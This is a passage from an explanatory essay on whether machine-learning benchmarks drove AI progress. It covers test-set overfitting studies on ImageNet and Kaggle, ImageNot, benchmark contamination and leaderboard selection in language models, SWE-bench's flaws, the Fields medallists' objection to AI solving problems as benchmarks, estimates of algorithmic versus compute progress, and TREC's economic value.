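Every model did worse on the new pictures, typically by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Later models lost slightly less than earlier ones, which doesn't fit the theory that researchers had been fitting their models to the old test pictures. That would also cause a drop, but the later models should have lost the most, since researchers had had more years to tune them. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 with about 1.7.

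Recht and colleagues found a likelier cause in how they had picked the pictures. Their workers looked at grids of 48 candidates and marked the ones that showed, say, a particular breed of dog. When the team built a test set from the pictures that workers marked most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. When it instead chose pictures that were marked about as often as the original ones, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test. The team had removed wrongly labelled pictures from both sets. A minor choice about data cleaning moved accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the whole range between the weakest and the strongest networks developed after AlexNet.

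With five guesses allowed per picture, the best model of 2018 dropped from 96% on the old pictures to 90% on the new ones, about the level of the 2013 contest winner on the old pictures. This makes the scores hard to treat as absolute measurements. Comparisons with the one researcher who labelled ImageNet photographs by hand are shaky for the same reason. Recht and colleagues also admit that their experiment could miss a form of overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount.

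Two image collections are a narrow base of evidence, so some of the same researchers turned to Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. As Netflix did for its prize, Kaggle splits each test set into a public part for the leaderboard and a private part for choosing the winner. The split is random, so a clearly lower score on the private part suggests that an entrant has tuned their model to the leaderboard. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

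Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at the 34 contests that Kaggle scored by plain accuracy. In all but one, public and private scores rose together almost one for one. In the exception, the organisers confirmed that the public and private test sets were not a clean random split. Among the top tenth of submissions, two more contests showed large gaps between the two scores. One had a public test set of only 90 examples, and the other had about 4,000 examples that came from only seven people. In the remaining contests, the best entries scored no more than about one point lower on the private set than on the public one. They still found more small discrepancies than chance would produce, especially among the top entries, so some overfitting probably happened, but too little to matter much.

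It is still partly unclear why the worst case doesn't occur. Mania and colleagues think one reason is that researchers keep building similar models. They took 66 ImageNet models and measured how often each pair was either both right or both wrong on a picture. The average was 85%, compared with the 62% expected if the models made mistakes independently. If two models share their mistakes, a test set that happens to give one too high a score will do the same for the other, so scoring the second adds little new risk. This similarity lets researchers safely test about four times as many models, if the models are fixed in advance, but it is far from the whole explanation. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that the worst case becomes milder as the number of classes grows, and ImageNet has 1,000. Another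 reason is that people who try to build good models rarely behave like the entrant with the random answers.

### ImageNot

The new ImageNet pictures came from the same website as the old ones and showed the same kinds of object. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) tested how different a dataset could be from ImageNet before the ranking of methods changed. Its dataset matches ImageNet in size, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 pictures each, but differs in nearly everything else. The classes are unrelated nouns, such as "cleats" and "batter", that don't appear in ImageNet, and the pictures come from a crawl of the web. A program assigned each picture to a class because its caption resembled the dictionary definition of the word. No human checked the labels, and many are wrong. A network trained to tell which of the two datasets a picture came from was right 97% of the time.

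Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine network designs, from AlexNet in 2012 to ConvNeXt in 2022, from scratch on ImageNot. Earlier studies had mostly tested networks already trained on ImageNet, which can't show whether the design itself is better. They also gave every design the same tuning budget, fixed beforehand, so that they couldn't keep adjusting a disappointing model until it ranked where they expected.

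The nine designs ranked in the same order on the second dataset as on ImageNet. Accuracy was much lower on the second dataset, at about 40% for AlexNet and 60% for the best design, compared with 57% and 85% on ImageNet. But the best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both. Across all nine designs, the relative gains on the two datasets were almost perfectly correlated (0.99).

Hardt concludes that benchmarks contribute to science mainly by ranking models, and that accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets. Freiesleben and Zezulka reach the same view after reviewing a wider set of ImageNet studies. If they are right, labelling errors are not a serious problem either, because errors that lower every model's score can leave the ranking unchanged. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* cites a proof that,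 to rank models, a benchmark builder with unreliable labellers should collect only one label per picture. Presumably the effort is better spent on labelling more pictures.

ImageNot is strong evidence that ImageNet's winners were good designs for recognising objects in photographs generally. Salaudeen and Hardt think it also suggests that a field working on ImageNot would have made the same advances, but the evidence for that is weaker. All nine designs are famous because they did well on ImageNet. Researchers tried and dropped many others over the same decade, and nobody has checked whether some of those would have won on ImageNot. Retraining existing designs also can't show which designs people would have thought of. Salaudeen and Hardt mention earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues in which the ranking of designs on smaller, older image collections matched ImageNet's less closely, so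 the match on ImageNot may depend a lot on its size and variety.

### Gains that disappeared

Other researchers have re-examined whole lines of published improvements and found little progress. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural-network methods from leading conferences for recommending products or films. They could reproduce seven with reasonable effort. Simple older methods, such as recommending what similar customers had chosen, often beat six of the seven when properly tuned. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

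*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found a similar result in metric learning, which trains a network to give similar pictures similar numerical codes so that a program can match faces or find a product from a photograph. Papers had reported more than twice the accuracy of methods a decade older. Many had compared a new method on a strong network with an old method on a weaker one, and had used the test set to decide when to stop training. When Musgrave and colleagues gave old and new methods the same network and tuning, the gains were marginal at best.

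This is compatible with the work on ImageNet, because the two kinds of study test different things. Recht and colleagues reran finished models and found that those with higher scores on the original pictures usually scored higher on newly collected ones too. The published explanation for a higher score can still be wrong. An author who spends three months tuning a new method and an afternoon tuning the old one will report a real difference between two programs, but readers will credit it to the new idea rather than the tuning. Salaudeen and Hardt avoided this problem by giving each design the same tuning budget. They also compared designs whose scores were far apart, whereas a typical paper claims a small gain. Even in the re-collected ImageNet test, the model in first place fell to third and the one in fourth rose to first, because less than half a point had separated them.

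Rankings also depend on which tests people choose. In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues showed that picking a different subset of tasks from several popular collections can change which method scores highest. Researchers seldom have a principled reason for choosing one subset over another, so a method can become popular partly because it happened to suit the standard tests of its day.

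### Whether the test measures the ability

Even if a ranking is stable and the comparison fair, a test may measure something other than what its name suggests. Psychologists call the match between a test and the ability it is supposed to measure construct validity, and they have long debated whether intelligence tests have it. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply psychologists' methods to benchmarks. Each broader claim based on a score needs its own support. Concluding from an ImageNet score that a model is better at ImageNet-like pictures requires only a decent sample. Concluding that it is better at other image tests also requires evidence that results transfer, and concluding that it is better at image classification requires an argument that the task, the pictures and the metric represent that ability.

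ImageNet does reasonably well on the first two steps, at least for rankings, but the third is harder. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet pictures could reasonably carry more than one label, though the benchmark accepts only one. Allowing five guesses makes up for this but produces some odd scores. A program that labels a picture of a miniature schnauzer "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" gets full marks, while one that answers with two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none, even if the dog is standing in a street. When experts relabelled pictures and allowed several correct answers, the differences between models shrank.

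Low scores also need careful interpretation. In 2017 sociologists ran a contest to predict how children in more than 4,200 families would be doing at age 15, using surveys that began at their birth. Entrants submitted 160 models. On a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average and 1 means perfect, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Some researchers took this as a sign that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka reply that one would first have to rule out that the sample was too small or that the survey lacked the right questions.

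Tests of language models are often worse in this respect. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 such tests from leading conferences. Around half of the tests set out to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without defining it clearly. Only 16% of the papers used statistical methods to compare models. A poorly defined test may still rank models usefully, but when a company reports a higher reasoning score, readers often can't tell what has improved.

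### What language models changed

Hardt doubts that rankings have remained stable in the era of large language models. On ImageNet, every entrant trained on largely the same images, so a higher score reflected a better method. A language model trains on a large part of the internet plus material that its developer keeps secret. Some of that material may be the test questions, but more often it is legitimate practice material of the same type. A weaker model that has trained on such material can outscore a stronger one that has not, which Hardt compares to a student cramming for an exam.

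*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) showed that training models on the kind of questions a benchmark contains can account for apparent progress. For the same amount of training computation, newer models beat older ones on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and on a test of school mathematics. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on similar questions, the newer models' advantage largely vanished. Better preparation is useful to people who have such questions, but it isn't the general improvement that the scores seemed to show.

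The same procedure can also be a remedy, which Hardt's group calls train-before-test. Evaluators give every model the same training on the benchmark's own training examples before scoring it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Without the added training, different benchmarks often ranked the same models in conflicting orders, even when the benchmarks were meant to measure similar skills. After it, each benchmark's ranking agreed much more closely with the others.

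So the ImageNet pattern may still hold when models are equally prepared. But the remedy requires the evaluator to train each model further, which companies with closed models may not allow. It also measures what a model could do after that training, while a hospital choosing a system to use next week would rather know how well it works as sold.

Companies now report results on dozens of tasks, and when these are combined into one ranking, the order of two models can also depend on which other models are included. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third, and the organisers rank models by adding up their places. A leads with 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 to B's 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Now two weaker models enter. They finish last on the first two tasks but land between B and A on the third. A's total becomes 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 while B's stays at 5, so B takes the lead though neither model has changed.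 Hardt says that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the top models in this way, and that the problem gets worse as the tasks become more varied. Averaging raw scores avoids this problem but combines percentages from tests of very different difficulty.

Developers can also choose which results the public sees. Chatbot Arena, for some years the best-known public ranking of chatbots, was based on visitors' choices between answers from two unnamed models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the one they liked. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their measured ratings varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated one would be rated about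 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ in quality, so some of the advantage from picking the best is genuine.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from users' votes, while 83 openly released models shared less than a third. The Arena's operators denied treating developers unfairly and said they had invited all of them to submit more models. That invitation does little for smaller developers if only large companies can afford to build 27 versions of a model.

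Some proposed fixes have their own problems. One is to keep adding questions that current models get wrong, so that the test gets harder as models improve. Hardt's group has proved that progress can stall after a few rounds of this. Another is to have one model grade another when human experts are scarce. Model judges tend to favour their own answers, and statistical corrections can remove this bias with the help of some human grading. But when the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human grades would.

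### From passing tests to mergeable code

Programming looked like a safer subject to benchmark because a computer can run the code. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI helped produce in 2024, contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a bug report and edits the project's code, and automated tests that it can't see check whether the change worked. For over a year, companies used this score as their main evidence of their models' programming ability.

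In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives two reasons. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which easily happens when the projects and their fixes are public, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Prior exposure raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so nobody could say how far a model near the top was from perfect. Faulty tests also give an advantage to a model that has memorized the original fix, because it can pass a test that an equally good but different solution would fail.

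Even sound tests leave out much of what programmers care about. Code that passes can still be hard to read, duplicate something the project already has, or break later. Maintainers, the people who look after an open-source project, reject working code for such reasons. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes on whether a maintainer would accept them into the project. In Anthropic's comparison the following month, its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%.

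This standard is closer to what software companies want. It is also harder to apply consistently, since maintainers disagree and their time is expensive. A benchmark builder who wants quick scores has to write down or automate the maintainers' judgement, and developers will then optimise for the automated version.

### The Fields medallists' objection

Checking is even better in mathematics, because a computer can verify every step of a formal proof. Mathematicians are instead arguing about whether the field's purpose is to produce correct proofs. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration against the way AI companies use famous problems. According to Howlett's *25 winners of math's ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, the declaration came a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics.

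In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Tao (2026) posted, the medallists accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields, but object to the push to solve them "as a benchmark". They write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. In the past the proxy was good. A famous problem resisted known methods, so anyone who solved it had almost certainly found a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, until a student could learn it from a textbook.

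The medallists fear that AI companies will skip all this. A company can announce a proof before anyone has isolated its new ideas or credited the earlier work it drew on. If no mathematician then absorbs the proof, the result is true but adds little to what people understand. Students may also lose out, since their teachers set them problems largely to develop their skills. The declaration contains no measurements of lost understanding, and the practice it criticises was only months old, so it is best read as a warning. More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September.

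In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works on AI at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, and the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. Nguyen compares the loss of famous problems to the arrival of satellite navigation, which made the skill of finding longitude unnecessary. The comparison assumes that having the answer is enough, which is the point in dispute. Satellite navigation gave sailors all they needed because they only wanted to know where they were, but the medallists say they need more than the answer.

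M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, shares the medallists' view of mathematics but thinks they are blaming the wrong people. Doğan argues that nobody should have expected companies to have the same aims as mathematicians, and that universities have spent decades judging mathematicians by their lists of papers, which also rewards results and ignores understanding. Doğan finds it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently, and would have liked the medallists to call for a change in how mathematicians reward each other.

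Timothy Gowers, who also holds a Fields Medal, disagrees with the premise. *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) says that mathematicians' temperaments vary, with some solving problems in order to understand and others, including Gowers, wanting to understand in order to solve problems. For the second group, solving the problem is the goal, and Gowers doesn't want to tell them their attitude is wrong. Gowers has had early access to OpenAI's models but has never taken money from the company.

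Gowers does agree with the medallists that people learn from working on a problem even if they don't solve it. At about 11, Gowers tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but noticed that taking differences between successive cubes, and then differences between those differences, produced a simple pattern. This made school lessons on polynomials much easier to understand, a benefit that a count of solved problems would not include.

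## Were benchmarks the cause, or computing power and data?

Benchmark scores rose over the same decades that chips became far faster and digital data far more plentiful. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, which compounds to about 3,000-fold in five years. Working out how much benchmarks contributed would require knowing how far AI would have progressed without them, given the same chips, data and money.

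Nobody can run that experiment, and it is hard even to describe. ImageNet supplied both the contest and the photographs, so a world with the photographs but no contest is rather artificial. Similarly, if Church is right that only strict evaluation could have won American funding for speech recognition in the 1980s, then assuming equal funding leaves out one of the main ways benchmarks helped. The narrower question that remains is whether researchers got more out of the resources they had because their methods were scored and ranked.

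### Explanations that start with hardware

The best-known argument for the importance of computing power is "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Sutton argued that general methods which can use ever more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that encode human knowledge of a problem. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of positions, and Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter because building in expert knowledge is satisfying and works at first, but later holds progress back. In this account, the falling price of computation drives progress, and benchmarks only make the results visible.

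The essay relies on chosen examples and doesn't count the methods that used a lot of computation and failed. It also doesn't explain how researchers learn which methods are worth the computation, and benchmarks could be how they learn it. In 2012 graphics chips cost the same for every team in the ImageNet contest, yet most teams weren't using neural networks.

In "The Hardware Lottery" (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued that an idea can win out over an equally good one because it better suits the chips and software of its day. Manufacturers developed graphics chips for video games, but these also happened to be good at the many simultaneous multiplications that neural networks need. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, researchers did much the same with a small number of graphics chips. Benchmarks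 don't remove this kind of luck, because researchers can only test a method on the machines they have.

Koch and Peterson also use computing power and data to explain the results of the two contests that did most to change the field. Hidden Markov models, which won DARPA's first speech contests, had existed since the 1960s. Linguists dismissed them as "dumb engineering", largely because computers were too slow and data too scarce to train them well. AlexNet's design was close to that of a network Yann LeCun had built in 1989. LeCun's network had three hidden layers and about 10,000 parameters (adjustable numbers). Graphics cards allowed the Toronto team to build one with eight layers and 60 million parameters. Koch and Peterson conclude that deep learning took over because it "uniquely benefited" from large datasets and faster chips, not because of a major intellectual advance.

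They see this as compatible with the influence of benchmarks. Researchers who judge methods by accuracy alone will favour whichever method becomes more accurate with extra hardware. If researchers had given equal weight to explainability, or to learning from few examples, the same chips might have made less difference to which method won. If so, hardware and benchmarks worked together, and there may be no meaningful way to separate their contributions.

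### Separating better algorithms from more computation

Researchers have made more headway on the related question of how much progress came from using more computation and how much from using it better. They define algorithmic progress as the fall in the training computation needed to reach a fixed score. Suppose reaching 60% on some test took 1,000 units of computation in 2021 and 125 in 2024. Efficiency then rose eightfold in three years, or twofold a year. A developer using the 2024 methods with ten times as much computation as in 2021 would do as well as one using the 2021 methods with 80 times as much. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress" instead, because better training data also lowers the computation needed.

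The simplest way to measure this is to retrain old and new models to the same level of performance. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for ImageNet and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used published results from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. They compared the models by prediction loss, which measures how well a model guesses the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. If the model gave probability p to the word that came next, its loss on that word is −ln p, so raising p from 1/4 to 1/2 lowers the loss from about 1.39 to about 0.69.

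Few of the 231 models had the same loss, so Ho and colleagues started from a formula that other researchers had found to fit language models well:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, and the other letters are constants estimated from data. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods make each parameter and each word of training text more effective every year, and they looked for the yearly rate that best fitted the published results. Their preferred version leaves out E, which they could not estimate reliably from their data. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

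Growth in computation contributed more over the same period. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the total efficiency gain implied by the 2024 study at about 22,000-fold and the growth in computation at about ten-million-fold. That is a little over four factors of ten for efficiency and seven for computation.

This kind of estimate can easily confuse the effect of new methods with the effect of size, because new methods usually arrive in bigger models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this by comparing models that differ only in size. It combines results from 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, then measures how much capability rose with computation alone in three families of Meta's Llama models, each built to a single recipe at several sizes. On average, capability rose by 0.168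 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of computation. The leading models were meanwhile gaining 0.297 units a year beyond what their extra computation explained. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6, so the computation needed for a given capability was falling about sixfold a year. This estimate depends heavily on which Llama family is used to measure the effect of computation. It is 4 with Llama 2 and 20 with Llama 3.1, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 50.

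How much of the progress came from computation and how much from better methods also depends on which models one looks at. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using a harder version of the MMLU question set. They attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to computation, which grew nearly 5,000-fold between the best model in the first part of their period and the best in the last. Methods shared across the field improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. Better methods mattered much more below the frontier, where the computation major developers needed to reach a low fixed score fell 50-fold. A company therefore needs more chips to get the top score, but can rely more on better methods to build a cheap, adequate model. Computation can't explain everything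 even at the frontier, since Epoch AI points to a more recent year in which capabilities rose without much growth in training computation.

### A few changes behind most of the gain

Thousands of papers report small improvements to neural networks. To test whether such improvements add up to the overall rise in efficiency, Gundlach and colleagues undid well-known improvements in a small modern language model and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced computation by less than a factor of two. At small scale, all the improvements they tested reduced it by less than a factor of ten combined, far short of the 22,000-fold rise in efficiency.

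They found a likely explanation by comparing designs at several sizes. Before 2017, the standard design for language was a recurrent network called an LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. The Transformer, introduced that year, lets a network compare all the words in a passage at once. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as a Transformer to reach a moderate loss (a measure of prediction error), but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The Transformer's advantage grew as models got bigger. If that trend held to the scale of 2023, an LSTM would need about 352 times as much computation as a Transformer.

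Changing how developers divide computation between a larger model and more training text also mattered more at larger scales. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that a developer with ten times as much computation make the model about 5.5 times larger and use about 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 a DeepMind team used a model called Chinchilla to show that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction contributed a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023. All the improvements that help equally at every scale together contribute a factor of only 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

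The extrapolation is a large one, because the LSTM runs used about 100,000 times less computation than the models of 2023, and a modest error in the measured trend would change the total a good deal. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune large Transformers, but nobody has done the same for large LSTMs. Even so, the result suggests that small improvements of the kind that fill most benchmark papers contributed little to efficiency, at least by this measure. That is evidence against the view that progress came mostly from steady, small gains on benchmarks. Benchmarks may still have mattered, because the Transformer's inventors presented it with record scores on a standard translation test, and those scores gave other researchers a reason to try it.

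It also makes any single rate of progress hard to interpret. The efficiency of a series of ever-larger modern models grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at a constant twofold advantage when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares several estimates and finds that they differ by an order of magnitude. Improvements that don't depend on scale amount to about 9% a year, while the falling price of running open models implies a gain of more than threefold a year.

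Better data may also explain much of AI progress. Millidge (2025) argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, and Patel and Han (2026) tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a typical published model design and a typical public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models using combinations of the two. Newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer designs 3.7-fold. They warn that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, and that new designs may have been valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

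Benchmarks also play an indirect role through training data. Researchers building recent text collections train a program to predict which text will improve a model's performance, then keep that text. They are hill-climbing on benchmark scores by changing the training data instead of the model.

| Estimate | Yardstick | Efficiency gain per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Prediction loss | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
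| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks combined | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Prediction loss, extrapolated to large models | 2.1× | Depends on scale and baseline |
| Patel and Han | Ten fairly easy benchmarks, small models | 1.6× | 1.5× to 1.65× |
| Epoch AI's overall guess | Judgement based on several studies | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The narrow range for Patel and Han covers only random variation between training runs. Epoch AI's guess includes improvements made after the initial training, which most of the other figures largely miss. In the same post, Epoch AI calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and adds that developers who tune models to benchmarks could make progress look faster than it is.

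None of these studies measures what benchmarks caused. They use benchmark scores or prediction loss to measure progress, and every model in them comes from a field that already worked with scores. Benchmarks had some part in the share due to computation, since companies buy chips partly because rising scores suggest that the spending pays off. But benchmarks cannot be credited with the whole algorithmic share, because researchers might have found the Transformer without a leaderboard. The historical record offers two rougher tests.

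### Benchmarks that stayed flat

If a good benchmark is enough to produce progress, scores should rise fairly steadily once researchers start competing. If progress depends on something outside the benchmark, such as faster chips or a new idea, scores should sometimes stay flat for years and then jump.

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) collected results from 3,765 benchmarks in language and vision. Of these, 654 had enough data to trace how the best score changed over time. Some benchmarks use several metrics, so this gave 1,079 curves, which a program then grouped by shape. In 460 curves, scores rose continuously. In another 378, they rose early and then levelled off. The remaining 241, or 22%, looked most like stagnation followed by a burst.

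So the flat-then-sudden pattern is fairly common but not typical. Ott and colleagues suggest that it may reflect a late breakthrough, but they sorted the curves only by shape and did not investigate what caused each burst. A flat stretch can also mean that few people were working on the benchmark. Nor does a curve classed as continuous growth rule out a sudden jump, since their example is ImageNet, where AlexNet produced one in 2012. The sample probably understates stagnation, because it includes only curves with at least five entries, and researchers tend to abandon benchmarks on which nobody makes progress.

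CASP is a better-documented case. Progress on the hardest proteins was flat for a decade, until DeepMind arrived with new methods and far more computing power. This fits the idea that progress can depend on help from outside the contest.

### Advances without a leaderboard to top

The scaling of language models is the best-known advance that did not depend on beating a public benchmark record. In their 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models of different sizes and found that prediction loss fell along smooth curves, now called scaling laws. When they divided computation well between model size and text, ten times as much computation lowered the loss by about 11% across a very wide range of sizes. They aimed to predict how a larger model would perform, which did not require outscoring another group.

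The curves gave OpenAI a reason to build GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. On SuperGLUE, a leading collection of language tests, GPT-3 scored 71.8 when it saw only a few worked examples of each task, while the best specialised system scored 89.0. A team that only wanted to top that ranking would have done better to keep adapting smaller models to it. OpenAI valued having one model that could attempt many tasks without further training.

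Whether this counts as progress without benchmarks depends on whether prediction loss, a number computed on a fixed set of texts, is itself a benchmark. Researchers had for years compared their models on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two of the collections that Ho and colleagues used in 2024, so loss on those texts is a benchmark in the full sense. Loss on a company's own held-out text is less clearly one, because rivals don't compete on it. Gundlach and colleagues call perplexity, which is loss in another form, "a dataset-relative benchmark" because results on different texts aren't comparable. Patel and Han ran into this problem and switched to ordinary benchmarks.

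Loss arguably gave researchers the quick, reliable feedback of a benchmark without the public contest. This case therefore suggests that the field can advance without leaderboards, but not that it can advance without a metric to optimize. Work on language models was also still connected to leaderboards. OpenAI introduced the first GPT model in 2018 with record results on nine of twelve tasks, which presumably made it easier to justify building larger models.

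### An attempt to put a price on a benchmark

Research on search engines includes a rare direct attempt to estimate what would have happened without a benchmark. In 1992 the US standards agency NIST started the Text REtrieval Conference, or TREC, an annual evaluation in which teams tried to find the documents relevant to a set of queries. Until then, the largest collection in common use had about 12,000 documents. TREC's first collection had about 750,000, along with queries and human judgements of which documents answered them.

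NIST later paid the research institute RTI International to estimate the programme's value. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, compared the actual history with an imagined one in which TREC never existed and no public agency supported anything like it. For the imagined history, they used contingent valuation, which means asking people directly what something is worth to them. They received 404 responses and based their American estimates on the 93 from the United States.

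After adjusting for the timing of costs and benefits, Rowe and colleagues estimated that TREC cost $16 million and brought researchers $53 million to $81 million in benefits, a return of $3.35 to $5.07 per dollar spent. The lower estimates count only the organisations that responded, and the higher ones extend the results to others. Respondents estimated that web search had become much faster at meeting people's needs between 1999 and 2009, and on average they credited TREC with 32% of the improvement. Rowe and colleagues calculated that without TREC's contribution, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours searching.

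These numbers rest on the opinions of people who had benefited from the programme. Of the 93 American respondents, 91 had used TREC's test collections. NIST defended surveying researchers by saying they were best placed to judge TREC's effects. That is true, but the researchers also had an interest in its survival and couldn't observe what would have happened without it. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, credited TREC with reviving research on search, but told the evaluators that it had mattered less for web search from the early 2000s, when its collections fell behind those of the search companies. His account fits poorly with crediting TREC for a third of the improvement over the same decade.

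Firmer evidence in the study comes from three researchers who tested each year's systems on the original 1992 collection. Most systems improved significantly by 1997, and the researchers' own improved by 20 to 25% a year. This shows real progress on a fixed task, but there was no similar field without a TREC for comparison.

The study also can't separate the effect of the contest from the effect of the data. Among American respondents who had used the test collections, 85% rated them very important to their research, compared with 55% for the annual workshops where teams compared results. Respondents may have valued the collections partly for the scoring and partly for free access to a large set of documents that few groups could have assembled themselves.

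## Did the winning methods come from earlier exploratory work?

Chips and data are useless without a method that can exploit them, and a benchmark can only rank methods that already exist. If researchers pursuing benchmark scores invented most of the winning methods, benchmark-driven selection can supply the new methods it needs. But if the inventors mostly ignored scores or did badly on them, the field has depended partly on work that its incentives discourage.

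### Two readings of the same history

Koch and Peterson contrast AI with the way American science was funded after the Second World War. Funders let scientists choose their own problems, because nobody can predict breakthroughs, and applied researchers later built on the results. AI had that freedom for thirty years and stagnated. Koch and Peterson credit its later success largely to letting outsiders set its tasks and judge its results by accuracy. They write that a machine that could pass for a person turned out to need "a market for artificial customer service agents, not a theory of a mind". They regard task-driven research as a way of making progress in its own right, rather than a by-product of basic science.

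Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks succeeded but dispute how much credit they deserve. They argue that benchmark-driven selection "has harvested more than it has planted", because it selected among ideas that earlier exploratory work had produced. Its success therefore depends on a supply of ideas it does not create. This dependence argument borrows the idea of exaptation from biology, the later use of a trait for a purpose other than the one it evolved for. Some bones in the mammalian ear, for example, were once part of the jaw, and natural selection could improve them for hearing only because they already existed for other reasons. Similarly, in this account, neural networks survived two long slumps in AI funding thanks to a few stubborn researchers and were later selected through benchmarks.

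Both accounts could be largely right, since one explains why the field sped up and the other explains where its methods came from. They conflict over whether a field organised around benchmark scores needs exploratory work. The history of particular methods helps somewhat, because it shows what each inventor wanted, how colleagues reacted and whether a score influenced the work.

### Backpropagation

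A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next. Adjusting a weight sensibly requires an estimate of how much a small change in it would change the network's error. Backpropagation calculates this for all the weights together, starting from the error and moving backwards through the network.

Suppose a tiny network has an input of 2 and two weights, 3 and 0.5. It multiplies the input by the first weight to get 6, then multiplies that by the second weight to get 3. If the right answer is 2, the squared error is 1, and it rises at a rate of 2 × (3 − 2) = 2 as the output increases. The output rises by 6 for each unit added to the second weight, so the error's rate for that weight is 2 × 6 = 12. The first weight acts through the second, so the output rises by only 2 × 0.5 = 1 for each unit added to it, and the error's rate is 2 × 1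 = 2. Lowering either weight slightly reduces the error, and lowering the second has about six times the effect.

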